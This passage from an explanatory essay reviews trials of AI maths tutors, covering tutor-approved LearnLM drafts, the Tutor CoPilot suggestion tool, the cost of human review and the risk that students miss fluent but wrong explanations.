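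| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors could be due to chance (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). Its lead of 10.1 points over hints is less likely to be due to chance (4.6 to 15.4). However, the researchers counted pupils who canceled a chat as having received a hint. If those pupils were less patient or less interested, the comparison makes tutoring look somewhat better than it was.

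The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without change. They edited the other 926, 44.3% of them to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. They edited another 33.6% of these drafts to make the facts or context clearer and 19.5% to change the tone. One tutor described pupils who got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question".

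In a review after the trial, tutors found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors. One attributed the answer "certain" to a pupil who had chosen "impossible", and another contained a stray Chinese word for triangle. The researchers classed only one of the five as a mathematical error.

Five errors in 3,617 messages is very few, but the review seems to have covered only the messages that tutors had changed, so the count would leave out any mistake that a tutor approved without noticing. Nobody planted errors in LearnLM's drafts to test how many the tutors would catch. When researchers planted errors in medical advice, physicians missed many of them, though a mathematics teacher can check school mathematics much more easily than a doctor can check a diagnosis.

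The written explanations make the model less likely to err, and the tutor makes an error less likely to go unnoticed. The pupil, who is least able to prevent or catch errors, does not have to do so. The small number of factual corrections suggests that the explanations were the main reason LearnLM stayed accurate, and that the tutors mainly had to judge when a pupil had had enough.

Employees of Google, which makes LearnLM, and Eedi, which runs the platform, ran the trial and wrote the report. Eedi also published the less flattering results of their second trial. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes 1,179 students in ten schools, each of whom had one kind of help throughout. Students with a human tutor or a supervised AI tutor got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for those with the app's standard help.

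Supervision seems to make an AI tutor about as good as a human one, but after ten weeks neither kind of tutoring had raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardized test, above those of students who got the standard help. Tutored students had covered less material, which may have canceled out their gains. One class period a week may also be too little to change a broad test score.

### An AI that advises the tutor

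In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the AI makes suggestions to a human tutor, and only the tutor writes to the student. The system is based on recordings of experienced teachers explaining how they respond to students' mistakes. During a chat, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, each following a different teaching strategy, such as asking a guiding question. The tutor can edit a suggestion, request another or ignore them all.

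The researchers randomly assigned 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company, to work with or without the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors taught mathematics to 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district. The table shows how often pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson. A session counted as a fail if the pupil did not attempt the test.

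| Tutors | Without Tutor CoPilot | With Tutor CoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

The gains were smaller for tutors who were already better. With the tool, pupils of lower-rated tutors did at least as well as pupils of higher-rated tutors without it. Many tutors rarely pressed the button, so these figures may understate how useful the suggestions were. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Since the average gain was 4 points, this implies tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten.

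In Li's statistics experiment, people who knew less lost more, but here the less skilled tutors gained most, because the skill they lacked was in teaching. FEV's ratings came from observations of how tutors ran their sessions. A tutor can be poor at helping a nine-year-old understand fractions and still be able to add them. Before the study, FEV's tutors often responded to mistakes with scripted messages such as "Please try again", or gave the answer. A tutor who does this has much to gain from a suggested question that is better, and she can see a mathematical error in the suggestion.

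When a student is learning a subject, *G* and *L* both depend on the knowledge the student lacks, so large gains come with large losses. A tutor's *G* depends on her teaching skill and her *L* on her knowledge of mathematics, so a tutor who knows the mathematics well but lacks teaching skill can have a large *G* and a small *L*.

Tutors evidently judged the suggestions, since some said in interviews that they had to simplify the occasional one that was "too smart" for the pupil's grade. But Wang and colleagues did not report how many suggestions were wrong or how many wrong ones reached a pupil, so the trial supports the explanation without testing it directly.

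In their messages, tutors with access to the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave generic encouragement less often, as one would expect if the tool improved teaching. It is less clear how much the pupils learned. Wang and colleagues had originally planned to measure success by an end-of-year mathematics test. They found no significant improvement on it, but the comparison was weak because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers had also developed the tool they were evaluating, though they registered their hypotheses in advance.

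*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Susanna Loeb co-authored both this review and the trial, so the review isn't independent confirmation.

### What the checking costs

Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a conventional coaching program. It is cheap because the school is already paying the tutor, so it doesn't help schools that can't afford tutors.

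Google and Eedi ran a small simulation to estimate the cost of having tutors approve an AI's messages. Six tutors taught, and six others played students. The trial couldn't measure this cost because its tutors switched between writing messages and checking LearnLM's.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
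| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors could handle more supervised chats at once, but each chat took longer, which offset much of the saving, and the cost per chat fell by only 13.6%. LearnLM accounts for less than half a penny of the 86 pence that a supervised chat costs, and the tutor's time accounts for the rest. A cheaper model would save almost nothing, but removing the tutor would cut the cost of a chat more than 200-fold.

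Catching factual errors alone hardly justifies the expense of tutor review. At about eight drafts per chat, the 3,617 drafts come from around 450 chats, or 90 for each factual error the tutors found. At 86 pence a chat, that is nearly £80 per error. The tutors also dealt with pupils' frustration, which may be worth more, but a school that wanted only accuracy would get better value from the written explanations, because a teacher writes each one once for all students, while a reviewer has to read every message.

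Written explanations are easiest to provide in subjects where questions have definite answers. The LearnLM team says that its trial provides limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature. Law also seems difficult. The chatbot in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* gave faulty feedback in 40% to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios and 6% to 27% of those about short-answer questions. An expert reviewer would be more useful in law than in school mathematics, but would also need longer to check each message.

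Eedi is already moving away from having expert tutors review everything. Bibi Groot, its chief impact officer, told The 74 that having them monitor the AI is "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and a human steps in only if a conversation goes wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, a registered trial of Eedi's platform with low-income middle-school students, a human tutor joins when the student asks for help.

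Both arrangements should work when a student is stuck or upset. They are less suited to cases where the system gives a fluent but wrong explanation, because the conversation still appears to be going well and the student has no reason to ask for anyone. The student then has to notice the error alone, and Li's participants rarely noticed errors even when they were paid to.

How much this matters depends on how often current models make such errors when they tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors with fairly simple instructions produced learning gains on the GRE, a US graduate-school entrance exam, equivalent to those of human tutors teaching one-to-one by video. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study in which an AI tool did worse than human teachers and struggled to give good feedback. The large trials now under way would be more informative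 if they reported separate results for students who got a wrong explanation.
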